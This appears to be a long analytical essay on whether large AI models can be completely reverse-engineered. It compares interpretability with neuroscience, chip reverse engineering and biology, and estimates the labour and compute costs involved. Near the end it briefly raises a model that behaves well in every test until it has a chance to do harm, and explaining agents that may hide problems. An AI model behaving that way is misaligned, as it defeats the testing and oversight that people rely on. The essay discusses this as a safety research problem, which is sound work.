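They hoped to recover the explanation that computer science students learn. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. If the instruction is an addition, the decoder activates the arithmetic unit, which contains an eight-bit adder. That adder is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each with a few transistors.

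Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time by locking it in the "on" position, then checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each of three games. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. No transistor in the chip is specialised for a game, although a neuroscientist might have called some of those 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". The 186 belong to general-purpose parts, such as adders, that one game needed and the others did not. The experiment showed which transistors a game depends on but not what they do, a distinction Hu and colleagues describe as the difference between causal relevance and causal role.

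The researchers then counted how often each transistor switched on shortly before a pixel appeared on the screen, and plotted this against the pixel's brightness. Neuroscientists draw similar "tuning curves" to find out what a biological neuron responds to. A few transistors were strongly tuned to a particular brightness, although none of the five examples in the paper was directly involved in setting it. Jonas and Kording think the tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game. For example, if the screen is darker in a stage that needs more additions, the transistors in the adder will appear tuned to dark pixels.

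Jonas and Kording also tried Granger causality, a statistical method that counts one signal as influencing another if the first signal's past improves predictions of the second's future. Neuroscientists often apply it to the average activity of brain regions, so they applied it to the average activity of five regions of the chip. The results correctly showed that the decoder affects the status bits and that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results. But when the chip ran Pitfall, the analysis missed the accumulator's effect on the registers, and when it ran Donkey Kong, the analysis wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. Even a perfect result would not have explained how the chip adds, because the averages don't show what individual gates do.

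The recordings were noise-free and covered every transistor, and the wiring map was complete, so missing data can't explain this failure. Jonas and Kording mainly lacked good hypotheses and experiments that isolated one function. They acknowledge that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them, and that disabling transistors would have been more informative if they had also controlled exactly which code the chip was running. They conclude only that neuroscientists would fail to understand the chip "given the approaches they are currently taking".

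An earlier thought experiment, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014), makes a similar point. A neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers with hammer damage and finds that those with display problems all have a damaged video card. The neuropsychologist has correctly located a function but still does not know how a video card works.

### How engineers understand chips

The obvious reply is that engineers do understand the 6502. Ken Shirriff's *The 6502 microprocessor chip* (2013) uses the Visual6502 map to explain one small circuit completely, from a formula down to the silicon. The circuit detects overflow, which happens when the sum of two signed numbers doesn't fit into eight bits. The largest signed number that fits is 127, so if the chip adds 80 and 80, it stores a pattern of bits that means −96 instead of 160. The circuit computes:

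overflow = (not a and not b and c) or (a and b and not c)

Here a and b are the top bits of the two numbers, which are 1 for negative numbers, and c is the carry into the top position. For 80 + 80, a and b are 0 and c is 1, so the circuit reports an overflow. It consists of three gates made from seven transistors, and it reuses two gates from the arithmetic unit.

A reader of the article put these same values into the formula, got an overflow and asked where the mistake was. The reader had the whole circuit and had predicted its output correctly, but had misunderstood what overflow means. This is a small example of having all the data about a mechanism but lacking the concept needed to understand it.

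The 6502 is an easy case, since its designers knew what every part was for and their concepts are in textbooks. A closer comparison is with engineers who analyse a chip without its design documents, for example to check it for hidden backdoors. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on this kind of work. The engineers start by recovering a netlist, which lists the chip's gates and the wires between them but gives no purpose for any of them. The analysis then has four steps:

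1. Divide the gates into groups. Gates that share a control signal, for example, often store the bits of a single number.
2. Identify the groups by comparing them with a library of known modules, such as adders and counters. Software can then prove that a group computes the same function as the library's version on every input.
3. Work out the algorithm that the modules carry out together.
4. Work out what the device uses that algorithm for.

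Most research covers the first two steps. *Embracing Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Security* (2022) describes a neural network that could assign more than 80% of gates to the right kind of module. Researchers have hardly explored the later steps, and for the last one Karadağ and colleagues found only proposals for manual analysis by experts. Most methods also assume an error-free netlist, which engineers rarely have for a real chip. The published tools are hard to build on because the reviewers could reproduce the main results with only seven of the 30 sets of tools and data they examined.

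This is good evidence that people can work out function from wiring, at least for chips. But the engineers depend heavily on their library of modules. Interpretability researchers have started a similar library, which includes induction heads, curve detectors and the Clock method for addition. Nobody knows how much of a large language model such a library could eventually cover.

In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster suggests that researchers without a library could stimulate a single transistor until they know how it works, then a handful of transistors until they recognise the basic gates, then a small circuit such as an adder, and so on to larger circuits. Benster points out that this works only if the system is modular, and that nobody knows whether the brain is. It is also uncertain whether artificial networks are modular.

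Better statistical methods also help to some extent. In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) returned to the 6502 and briefly changed the state of each transistor that behaved differently from the rest, to see which others it affected. They trained a neural network on the results for half of the transistors to recognise cause and effect from ordinary recordings, then tested it on the other half. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.48, compared with 0.13 for Granger causality. It did about as well on two games it had not been trained on.

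The experiments also showed that a wiring map is a poor guide to what affects what at a given moment. Changing one transistor affected no others, despite its connections. Changing a second affected much of the chip at some moments and almost nothing at others. Even a correct list of causes and effects is not an explanation, because someone has to recognise that a certain group of transistors makes up an adder.

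Seol (2026) argues in *The Giant Hippocampus* that AI interpretability methods such as probes and activation patching repeat the mistakes of the 6502 study, and that if the 6502 is hard to interpret even with complete knowledge of its 3,510 transistors, a model with 175 billion parameters can't be any easier. The premise is wrong, because people with the right concepts can interpret the 6502 from that knowledge. Interpretability researchers can also write prompts that isolate one task, a kind of experiment that Jonas and Kording lacked.

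However, the tuning-curve result suggests that a label based only on the text that activates a neuron could be as misleading as a transistor's tuning to dark pixels. Replacement tests like the one by Tigges and colleagues are therefore more convincing.

### The worm *C. elegans*

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, the first for any whole nervous system. The diagram had gaps, and *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) criticised earlier attempts to fill them by assuming that some neurons were typical of others. Newer maps cover the whole body of both sexes, including the connections to muscles.

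The wiring map of *C. elegans* has helped biologists find circuits for sensation and movement. But Emmons (2024) writes in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits* that descriptions of the circuits behind the worm's behaviour are still incomplete and that the functions of many neurons remain unknown. Biologists have worked on this system for almost 40 years, and it has fewer neurons than a single layer of most artificial networks.

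Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test of how much the wiring explains, reported in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They used light to activate one neuron at a time in the worm's head while recording the others. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, activating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second.

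A simulation based on the wiring diagram only partly predicted the measured responses. The strength of each connection in the simulation was based on the number of synapses, and whether it was excitatory or inhibitory was inferred from gene activity. Pairs of neurons with a strong predicted response tended to have a stronger measured one, but across all pairs, the predicted sizes fitted the measured sizes poorly. Some neurons responded strongly when the simulation predicted almost no response, and many directly connected pairs showed no effect.

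Randi and colleagues then tested whether the mismatch arose because the simulation had the right connections but the wrong strengths and signs. One neuron, for example, has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour with one chemical but actually excites it with another. When they chose the strengths and signs that best fitted the measurements, without adding any connections, the agreement improved but remained poor.

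Another possibility was that signals travel outside the wiring. Neurons can release chemicals called neuropeptides, which drift through the tissue to cells that the releasing neuron has no synapse with. In mutant worms that largely lack this kind of signalling, the measurements matched the wiring diagram better, though still not well. Three kinds of neuron normally respond to a neuron called RID despite having no direct connection to it, but in the mutants they responded weakly or not at all. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through neuropeptides, some of them in less than a second.

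This failure is therefore mainly due to missing data, and artificial networks have nothing like neuropeptides.

Better data have not yet led to a full explanation either. The new measurements predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring did, but they are essentially a large table of which neurons affect which others. They are also limited because the worms could not move during the recordings and belonged to a strain that crawls at no more than about a fifth of the normal speed. The researchers stimulated only one neuron at a time, and the responses varied between trials.

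Models of smaller circuits have been more successful. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) simulates a core group of neurons that control crawling, and finds that without any input they settle into a state that favours forward movement. But according to *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026), the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, activity and behaviour is still unresolved. Biologists do not yet know every connection strength and chemical signal in the worm, so it is hard to tell how much would remain unresolved if they did. The worm is therefore weak evidence that complete data would not be enough.

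### The fruit fly

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024) maps the brain of a female fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Earlier maps left out large regions, including most of the areas that process vision. The new one lets researchers trace a path from the sense organs through the brain to the neurons that control movement. It omits the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In 2025, researchers released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord together, with more than 160,000 neurons.

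Researchers have used the map to build a remarkably simple simulation of the whole brain, which they describe in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). Each simulated neuron has a voltage that leaks back towards a resting level. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires and changes the voltage of every neuron it connects to by:

change = sign × number of synapses × constant

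The sign is positive for excitatory neurons and negative for inhibitory ones, and the constant is the same for the whole brain. Suppose the constant is 0.3 millivolts and a neuron fires at 7 millivolts above its resting level. A signal through 20 excitatory synapses then adds 6 millivolts, which is not quite enough to make the neuron fire, but a second such signal soon afterwards would raise it past 7 millivolts.

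The researchers didn't train the simulation on any task. When they activated its sugar-sensing neurons, it predicted which other neurons respond to sugar and which ones the fly needs to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons in the feeding region would make motor neurons fire, and the researchers confirmed predictions by using light to activate neurons in real flies. The simulation also identified a small circuit that makes flies clean their antennae.

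These results are impressive for a model that contains little besides the wiring, and they show that a model can sometimes work despite missing data. But feeding and grooming are favourable cases, since researchers already knew which sensory neurons start the behaviour and which motor neurons carry it out. *Disentangling how the brain is wired* (2024) likewise notes that wiring maps have been most valuable for circuits that biologists had already studied in many genetic and behavioural experiments.

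Another approach is to let training fill in the missing numbers. In 2024, Lappalainen and colleagues built an artificial network with the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion in videos. Training determined 734 numbers, which mostly stood for properties the map doesn't contain, such as connection strengths. The trained network's activity agreed with many earlier recordings from real flies. However, the researchers had to know that this part of the brain detects motion. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues point out in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) that the numbers might have to change if the assumed task were different.

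*Connectomes*, a 2026 review, describes simulations like these as twins of the wiring, not of the living brain. Researchers have to guess whether a connection is excitatory or inhibitory from the chemical that the neuron probably releases, and wrong guesses cause errors in the simulated activity. The number of synapses is also an imperfect guide to a connection's strength, and the simulations leave out what happens in the branches of real neurons. According to the review, they are therefore useful for predicting the behaviour of groups of neurons but not of single cells. Most of these problems are due to missing data, so they don't apply to artificial networks.

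### A piece of mouse cortex

Maps of wiring and recordings of activity usually come from different animals, which makes them hard to compare. The MICrONS project, which published its results in 2025, collected both from the same cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. Researchers recorded neurons there while the mouse watched videos, then sliced the tissue and mapped its roughly 500 million synapses.

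In one of the accompanying papers, *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding and colleagues found that neurons that respond to similar features are more likely to connect, even after accounting for the distance between them. They also found a similar pattern in artificial networks they trained on a simple classification task. Removing connections between similar neurons damaged those networks more than removing random connections.

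A general rule like this could make a large system easier to explain, and it applies to both brains and artificial networks. But it describes a tendency among thousands of neurons, and doesn't explain what any particular group computes or how the mouse recognises what it sees.

Missing data is again part of the reason for the missing explanation. Kording and colleagues say that most datasets that combine structure with activity, as MICrONS does, lack molecular detail, measurements of synaptic currents, or enough experiments in which researchers intervene. They propose collecting all of this for small tissue samples and training a model to predict the properties of synapses and neurons from images alone. They suggest the retina as an early test because biologists know its cell types well and can control exactly what light enters it. They write that if the method fails even there, the programme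 fails.

Kording and his co-authors describe the bottleneck as "shared calibration data, not ideas". Their aim in 2026 is a simulation that correctly predicts how neurons will respond to drugs or stimulation. Kording and Jonas had argued in 2017 that more data would not be enough, but for a different goal, which was to explain how the system processes information. A perfect simulation of a mouse's brain would be a huge achievement, but it would leave neuroscientists roughly where interpretability researchers begin, with a system they can run, record and change at will but don't yet understand.

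### A cell with 473 genes

The same question arises outside neuroscience. In 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute announced JCVI-syn3.0, a bacterium with 473 genes, in *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome*. Its genome is smaller than that of any known natural organism that can grow and divide on its own. The researchers synthesised the whole genome, so they knew its full DNA sequence.

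Researchers made the minimal cell by removing genes from a larger synthetic genome. Their first design, based on general biological knowledge and limited data about which genes the cell could lose, did not produce a living cell. Later experiments revealed many genes that a cell can survive without but needs for healthy growth. Some pairs of genes also back each other up, much like the backup attention heads in GPT-2 small, so the cell can lose either gene but not both.

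The researchers could not assign a specific function to 149 of the 473 genes, almost a third. For some, they could tell the gene's general role, such as making a protein that carries something across the cell's membrane, but not what the protein carried. By 2019, biologists working with a slightly larger version of the cell, with 493 genes, had reduced the number of genes with unclear functions to 91, including 30 that the cell can't live without.

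Researchers have often learned that a gene matters before learning what it does. JCVI-syn3.0 divides into cells of irregular shapes and sizes. In 2021, Pelletier and colleagues found that restoring seven genes together made it divide normally. Two were known cell division genes, but the exact functions of the other five were unclear.

The main obstacle here is probably missing data. A genome contains instructions for making parts but doesn't directly show what each protein binds to, how fast it works or where in the cell it goes. Biologists have to measure these things in a cell less than a thousandth of a millimetre across. They may also lack some concepts, since an essential gene that resembles nothing familiar could be part of a process nobody has described. The same could be true of an attention head that a model needs for reasons nobody understands.

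## How much labour, computing and money a complete account would take

There is no accepted estimate of what it would take to explain a large language model completely. Researchers have described some of the effort behind individual circuits, which makes a rough estimate possible. That estimate varies by a factor of more than 10,000 depending on a few assumptions, so it is mainly useful for finding out which assumptions matter.

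### An extrapolation from one circuit

The curve circuit that Olah described to 80,000 Hours has about 50,000 parameters. A model with a trillion parameters is 20 million times larger:

1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = 20,000,000

Olah also said that symmetry had made the curve circuit about 50 times simpler. The circuit contains rotated copies of the same detector, connected in the same way, so researchers only had to work out one of them. The same saving in the larger model would reduce the factor from 20 million to 400,000.

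However, this second step may count the saving twice, because the curve circuit's symmetry had already reduced the hours people needed to explain it. The factor of 400,000 is right only if the large model can be simplified a further 50-fold. If the model has as much symmetry as the curve circuit, the factor is 20 million, and if it has none, the factor is a billion.

Nobody seems to have published how many hours it took to work out the curve circuit. Olah started trying to explain neurons through their weights in 2018, Cammarata later did much of the detailed work, and *Curve Circuits* came out in January 2021 with six authors. Olah and colleagues mention "thousands of hours" spent studying individual neurons, but that covers more than curves. For *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand to check a single neuron, and had trouble with the faint curves because of afterimages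 from staring at one kind of picture.

Two person-years, or about 3,500 hours, seems a reasonable guess for the circuit, though the true figure could easily be a few times higher or lower. The estimate for the large model is 40 million person-years, which would cost $8 trillion at $200,000 per person-year including overheads, a modest rate for an AI researcher. The further 50-fold saving would reduce this to 800,000 person-years and $160 billion.

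Effort might instead grow with the number of distinct mechanisms. The largest Gemma 3 model has 27 billion parameters and about 1.3 million neurons. At the same ratio, a trillion-parameter model would have about 48 million neurons. If these came in families of ten, like the curve detectors in one layer of InceptionV1, there would be about 5 million mechanisms to explain. OpenAI's researchers took about a day to interpret each of three circuits in their sparse networks. At that speed, with 220 working days in a year, explaining all the mechanisms would take about 23,000 person-years.

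| Assumption | Person-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Effort grows with parameters | 40 million | $8 trillion |
| The same, with a further 50-fold saving | 800,000 | $160 billion |
| 5 million mechanisms, one day each | 23,000 | $4.5 billion |
| 500,000 mechanisms, one day each | 2,300 | $450 million |

Most of the drop from the first row to the third comes from assuming faster work. If each of the 5 million mechanisms took two person-years, as the curve circuit did, the total would be 10 million person-years, still a quarter of the first row's total. One day per mechanism is also very optimistic for an ordinary model, because the circuits behind that figure were simple and came from unusually readable networks.

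The lower rows also leave out the work of explaining how the mechanisms interact. If each mechanism interacts with 100 others, and each interaction takes an hour to check, the 250 million checks would add about 140,000 person-years to the third row.

Jacob Hilton's figure of less than 0.01%, which *Media Monitor* reported, allows a crude comparison. If researchers have spent 1,000 person-years getting that far (a guess), the rest would take more than 10 million at the same rate. This is close to the higher estimates, but Hilton's percentage is a judgement, not a measurement.

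All these figures depend on the assumption that enough labour will eventually produce an explanation. If a large model contains many parts as hard to explain as ARC's 432-parameter network, multiplying hours per parameter by the number of parameters will not give a meaningful total.

### Olah's answers to the scaling problem

Olah called scaling the main downside of studying circuits, but was optimistic and gave several reasons. There is now some evidence on each.

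Olah thought features often become clearer in larger models. A weak model may lack the capacity to form the right concepts, so it represents things in a confused way. He thought the most rigorous evidence came from a paper by Hilton, which found that features became easier to interpret as researchers trained models on more varied data.

Later evidence partly supports this. In the retrained InceptionV1 networks that Cammarata compared, the larger versions had more specific neurons and stayed broadly legible. If this pattern holds, larger models would have more parts to explain, but each part would be no harder to explain. Measurements by inneratom-ai are consistent with this. In all four families of dense models, the number of neurons needed for each token grew more slowly than the number of parameters. This is a reason to prefer the lower rows of the table, but total effort would still rise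 with model size.

Olah's next reason was that patterns called motifs recur throughout a network, so researchers can explain many circuits at once. The idea comes from systems biology. The most useful motif so far is the symmetry that simplified the curve circuit. Another motif is the union, in which a neuron combines two cases, such as dog heads facing left and right. Olah acknowledged that knowing about unions doesn't save much work.

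Language probably has no regularity as convenient as rotation. A curve at 30 degrees has the same shape as a curve at 60 degrees, but words such as "Colorado" and "tornado" aren't related in this way. Most of what a language model learns is also less regular than modular addition. Cammarata's motif of recursive generalization describes how a neuron acquires related meanings, but researchers still have to find out what those meanings are. More promisingly, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so researchers may not have to learn a new code for each layer.

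Olah also hoped that identifying larger structures would help researchers decide where to look. A doctor who knows that a patient has a heart problem doesn't need to study the foot. If researchers could find the part of a model that handles social reasoning, they could examine it closely and ignore the part that recognises fruit.

This would save a lot of work on a specific safety question, but it wouldn't reduce the work of a complete account, which has to include the fruit. People are also bad at guessing what a network contains. When Olah's group studied CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, they found that about 5% of its last layer was about geography. Olah said he would not have predicted that "in a hundred years". The group also found neurons for nearly every trait that US anti-discrimination law protects, including pregnancy. A researcher who had looked only for race and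 gender would have missed most of them.

### Assigning 1,000 people

Olah's simplest suggestion was to hire more people. It did not seem "entirely crazy" to Olah to have 1,000 people systematically audit important networks, and Olah compared that figure to the number of people who work on internet security. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked why society shouldn't assign 10,000 or even 100,000.

By the estimates above, 1,000 people would need about two years in the most optimistic case, 23 years with 5 million mechanisms, and 800 or 40,000 years if effort grows with parameters. Developers replace their leading models within months, so even two years would be too long unless most of the explanation carried over to the next model. A workforce of 100,000 would cut the 800 years to eight, but it's hard to see where so many trained people would come from.

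The field is far smaller than that. In early 2021, more than 600 people had joined the public chat channel for work on circuits, but most were presumably not full-time researchers. Olah said then that the neuroscience community was orders of magnitude larger. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has since raised $150 million in a single funding round, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026). If it spent all of that on staff at $200,000 a year each, it could pay for 750 person-years, about a third of the most optimistic estimate. Goodfire also has other aims, such as controlling what models learn during training.

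### Computing, storage and labels

Computing costs much less than human labour in this work. In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. The company said that training the autoencoders took about 15% of the computing used to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and that the stored activations filled about 20 pebibytes.

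A standard approximation for the number of operations needed to train a model is six times its parameters times its training tokens. Gemma 2 9B trained on 8 trillion tokens:

6 × 9 billion × 8 trillion ≈ 4.3 × 10²³ operations

Fifteen per cent of this is 6.5 × 10²² operations. An AI chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would take about 45,000 hours, which would cost roughly $100,000 to rent. Storage may cost more, since 20 pebibytes at a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month come to about $450,000 a month.

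DeepMind's second collection, for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, was much larger. The company said it stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. The five Gemma 3 models have about 44 billion parameters in total, so the dictionaries have more than 20 times as many parameters as the models themselves. At the same ratio, a trillion-parameter model would need dictionaries with over 20 trillion parameters. A large AI company could afford this, but a university probably could not.

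Labelling costs even less. In 2024, the research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with an open Llama model, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At these prices, labelling the 34 million features in Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet would cost between $29,000 and $193,000, and labelling both poles of 48 million neurons would cost at most about $540,000.

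These prices are for labels that a model writes after reading a few examples, without running experiments. Tigges and colleagues had agents run experiments on each neuron, which presumably cost more. Even at $10 per neuron, describing 48 million neurons would cost $480 million, about as much as the lowest estimate for human labour. Whether that would buy a complete account depends on how far people can trust the agents' descriptions and whether the agents can also explain how the parts work together.

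### What AI agents can do

In 2021, Olah regarded automation as a good fallback but not his favourite approach. This was partly because he preferred people to understand things, and partly because the proposals combined immature ideas from AI alignment with immature ideas about circuits, which gave them many ways to fail. Most recent progress has nevertheless come from automation. Software has searched for circuits for several years, and AI agents have started to explain the circuits it finds.

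Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested agents on 84 small circuits with known answers. The circuits came from transformers that other researchers had trained to match simple programs for tasks such as counting and sorting. One circuit computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. Its first part marks each x, and its second part averages the marks. After "x a x b", the output is one half.

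The agent receives five examples of inputs and outputs and a list of the circuit's parts. For each part, it guesses what the part does and writes code to test the guess by changing that part's activity. If the test refutes the guess, the agent tries again. At the end, it puts each part into one of five categories, describes the part in words, and says what the whole circuit does.

Khan and colleagues had two language models score each description from 0 to 1, with half marks for partly correct ones, and used the lower score. On a sample of ten tasks, the models' scores mostly matched those given by people.

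| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts in the right category | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Average score for descriptions of parts | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Circuits with the right task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

An agent that put every part in the most common category would have been right 44% of the time, so the category scores are less impressive than they look. The descriptions are a better test, and even the best agent scored only 0.59 on them. Gemini identified the task of 83% of the circuits but scored much lower on their parts, which suggests that an agent can work out what a circuit does without knowing how the circuit does it. An agent can infer much about the task from the examples of inputs and outputs alone.

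The stronger models usually made sensible guesses but failed more often at testing them, because the test was incomplete, the code didn't run, or the agent finished without settling on an explanation. Better models may well fix much of this, and newer ones have come out since the experiments. But the circuits were very small, averaging about two parts. If an agent explains each part correctly 79% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get every part of a ten-part circuit right only about 9% of the time.

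The researchers also tested the models on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Claude correctly explained eight of the circuit's ten parts, including some that turned out to be redundant. GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly. This is encouraging, but it is only one circuit, and other researchers had already found it and published an analysis.

Published circuits are a problem for such tests because the agent's model may have been trained on papers describing them. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 explain six circuits from earlier papers. Its explanations often matched the human ones, but the model showed signs of having memorised at least one of the circuits and could guess others from superficial clues. Being free to design experiments did not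 clearly help the agent, which did no better than a much simpler system in which the same model was given a fixed set of results and answered in one pass.

Some of the disagreements arose because the human explanations were wrong. Researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160m a "previous token" head, meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. If experts' labels contain such errors, an agent that matches the labels perfectly will repeat them. They therefore suggest a test that doesn't need experts. If two parts do the same job, as the agent's descriptions imply, swapping them should make little difference.

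The agent made an average of 14 tool calls to study each part. At that rate, 48 million neurons would require about 680 million calls. If each call took a second and 1,000 ran at once, they would finish in about eight days, not counting the time the agents spend thinking. Machine time is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle.

The tools may be a greater obstacle. Mechanistic tools let an agent look inside a model, but it can also investigate the model just by talking to it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), current mechanistic tools, such as activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations), have given agents no clear advantage in practice. Agents may therefore get better at auditing models without getting much better at explaining how they work.

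Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* is more optimistic. It predicts that interpretability will soon have "scaling laws" that let researchers predictably turn computing power into better understanding. A complete account would then depend mainly on money, but researchers would need a measure of understanding that improves steadily as they spend more. The closest existing example is discouraging, because the formula for GPT-4's autoencoders levels off no matter how large the dictionary gets.

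### Explanations that only a machine can follow

If AI agents eventually produced an account that predicted everything a model does, it could be valuable even if no person could follow it, though it would not be complete reverse engineering. A company might reasonably rely on an estimate of how often a model will fail, of the kind ARC wants, when deciding whether to release the model. But people would have to trust the agents that produced the account, and those agents could have the same hidden problems as the model they explain.

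Olah discussed with 80,000 Hours the related worry that a superintelligent system might think thoughts that people can't. Olah cited the designer Bret Victor's point that people can't hear ultrasound but can see it by connecting a microphone to an oscilloscope. Tools might similarly translate a model's unfamiliar concepts into a form that people can understand. Olah accepted that this might stop working at some level of ability, but thought that understanding systems up to and somewhat beyond human level would be a big gain for safety.

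A more likely outcome is an account that is too long for anyone to read in full, although people can follow any part of it. Reading 48 million neuron descriptions at 30 seconds each would take 400,000 hours, or about 230 person-years. A large organisation could pay people to do that, but reading a description does not show whether it is correct. Checking a random sample would be cheaper. If experts examined 1,000 descriptions and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 0.3%, which would still allow up to 144,000 wrong descriptions. A sample of this size would also probably miss a dangerous mechanism that involves only a handful of neurons.

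If AI agents wrote and checked nearly all of the descriptions, whether people understood the model would depend partly on how understanding is defined. People say that biologists understand cells fairly well, even though no single biologist knows everything that biologists know about them. But a human expert has usually studied each part of that knowledge closely, while most parts of the model would have no human expert.

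### What large biology projects have cost

Biologists have more experience with projects on this scale. The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute. More than 2,800 researchers shared credit for the finished sequence.

To map the female fruit fly's brain, software traced the neurons through microscope images, and people then spent about 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. A mouse's brain has about 500 times as many neurons, so the same process would take about 17,000 person-years of correction, or $3.3 billion at $200,000 per person-year. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, also put the cost of mapping the connections in a mouse's brain in the billions of dollars, unless software took over more of the checking.

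The US BRAIN Initiative has the broader aim of developing better tools for studying the brain. In 2014, an advisory group recommended that the National Institutes of Health spend $4.5 billion on it over ten years.

| Project | Cost | Duration | People | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | $2.7 billion (1991 dollars) | 1990 to 2003 | Over 2,800 researchers | Sequence of about 92% of the human genome |
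| Fruit fly connectome | About $7 million for corrections, at $200,000 per person-year | Images published in 2018, map in 2024 | 33 person-years of corrections | Wiring map of 139,000 neurons |
| BRAIN Initiative, as recommended in 2014 | $4.5 billion | 2016 to 2025 | Hundreds of laboratories | Tools, recordings, cell atlases and wiring maps |
| Mouse connectome, extrapolated from the fly | $3.3 billion for corrections | 17 years with 1,000 people | 17,000 person-years | Wiring map of about 70 million neurons |
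| Complete account of a trillion-parameter model, extrapolated | $450 million to $8 trillion | 2 to 40,000 years with 1,000 people | 2,300 to 40 million person-years | Explanation of how the model computes |

The last row differs in kind from the others. The biological projects mostly pay for collecting data, which the developers of an AI model already have when training ends. These budgets are therefore evidence that governments will spend billions on basic knowledge about a complex system, but they don't indicate how much it would cost to explain one.

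The cost of collecting data can also fall much faster than the cost of explaining it. Sequencing a human genome cost nearly $100 million in 2001 and less than $1,000 about two decades later. Finding out what genes do has not become 100,000 times cheaper, even for the minimal cell. Labelling a neuron may be getting cheaper in the way sequencing did, but explaining how millions of neurons combine is more like working out what the genes do.

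Biology has no finished example from which to estimate that second cost. The closest is the worm *C. elegans*, which biologists have only partly explained in the 40 years since they mapped its wiring. They spent much of that time on measurements that an interpretability researcher could make in an afternoon, so explaining the same number of artificial neurons should take far less work, but without a complete account of the worm, nobody can say how much less.

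## The case for and against making complete understanding the goal

Nobody knows what a complete account of a large model would cost, or whether one is possible at any price. Research groups have still had to decide whether to aim for one, and some have published their reasons. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both stopped treating complete understanding as their main goal. Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers behind the weight-sparse networks, has argued for keeping it as the goal, and Goodfire has explained why it expects the field to succeed.

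These decisions are evidence about whether complete understanding is achievable, but they also reflect how urgent other work seems. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, DeepMind's researchers write that they want their work to be useful within about ten years, and they particularly value work that would be useful within two to five, in case very capable AI arrives that soon. Someone who expected such AI in 50 years could agree with them about the technical obstacles and still choose differently.

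The opinions are not independent either. Gao's essay appeared in December 2025, four days after DeepMind's post, and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic gave feedback on drafts of both. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the field's success. DeepMind's team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders before giving them lower priority, so its disappointment is harder to dismiss than that of people who never tried them.

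### Telling hypotheses apart

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by Gao, compares understanding a model to debugging a program. Programmers can add lines that print a variable's value and run the program again, but each run reveals only a little. With a debugger, which lets them inspect a program as it runs, they often notice at once that several of their assumptions were false. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help in the same way when a model's behaviour fits more than one explanation. For example, an honest model and one that behaves well only until it has a chance to do harm could give identical answers in every test. If so, the theory of He et al. implies that no number of such tests could tell them apart.

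This is a strong argument for looking inside a model, but it supports examining every part only if the important computation could be in any of them. That is a reasonable worry when a model might have something hidden in it.

Gao also argues that future systems will probably differ from current ones, and that researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when a new design would defeat it. By comparison, people who fix software by changing settings until it works don't know when it will break again. Gao accepts that weight-sparse training can't itself scale to the leading models, but hopes it could produce a fully interpretable GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018. Patterns in that model might then make GPT-2 easier to explain, and so on for larger models.

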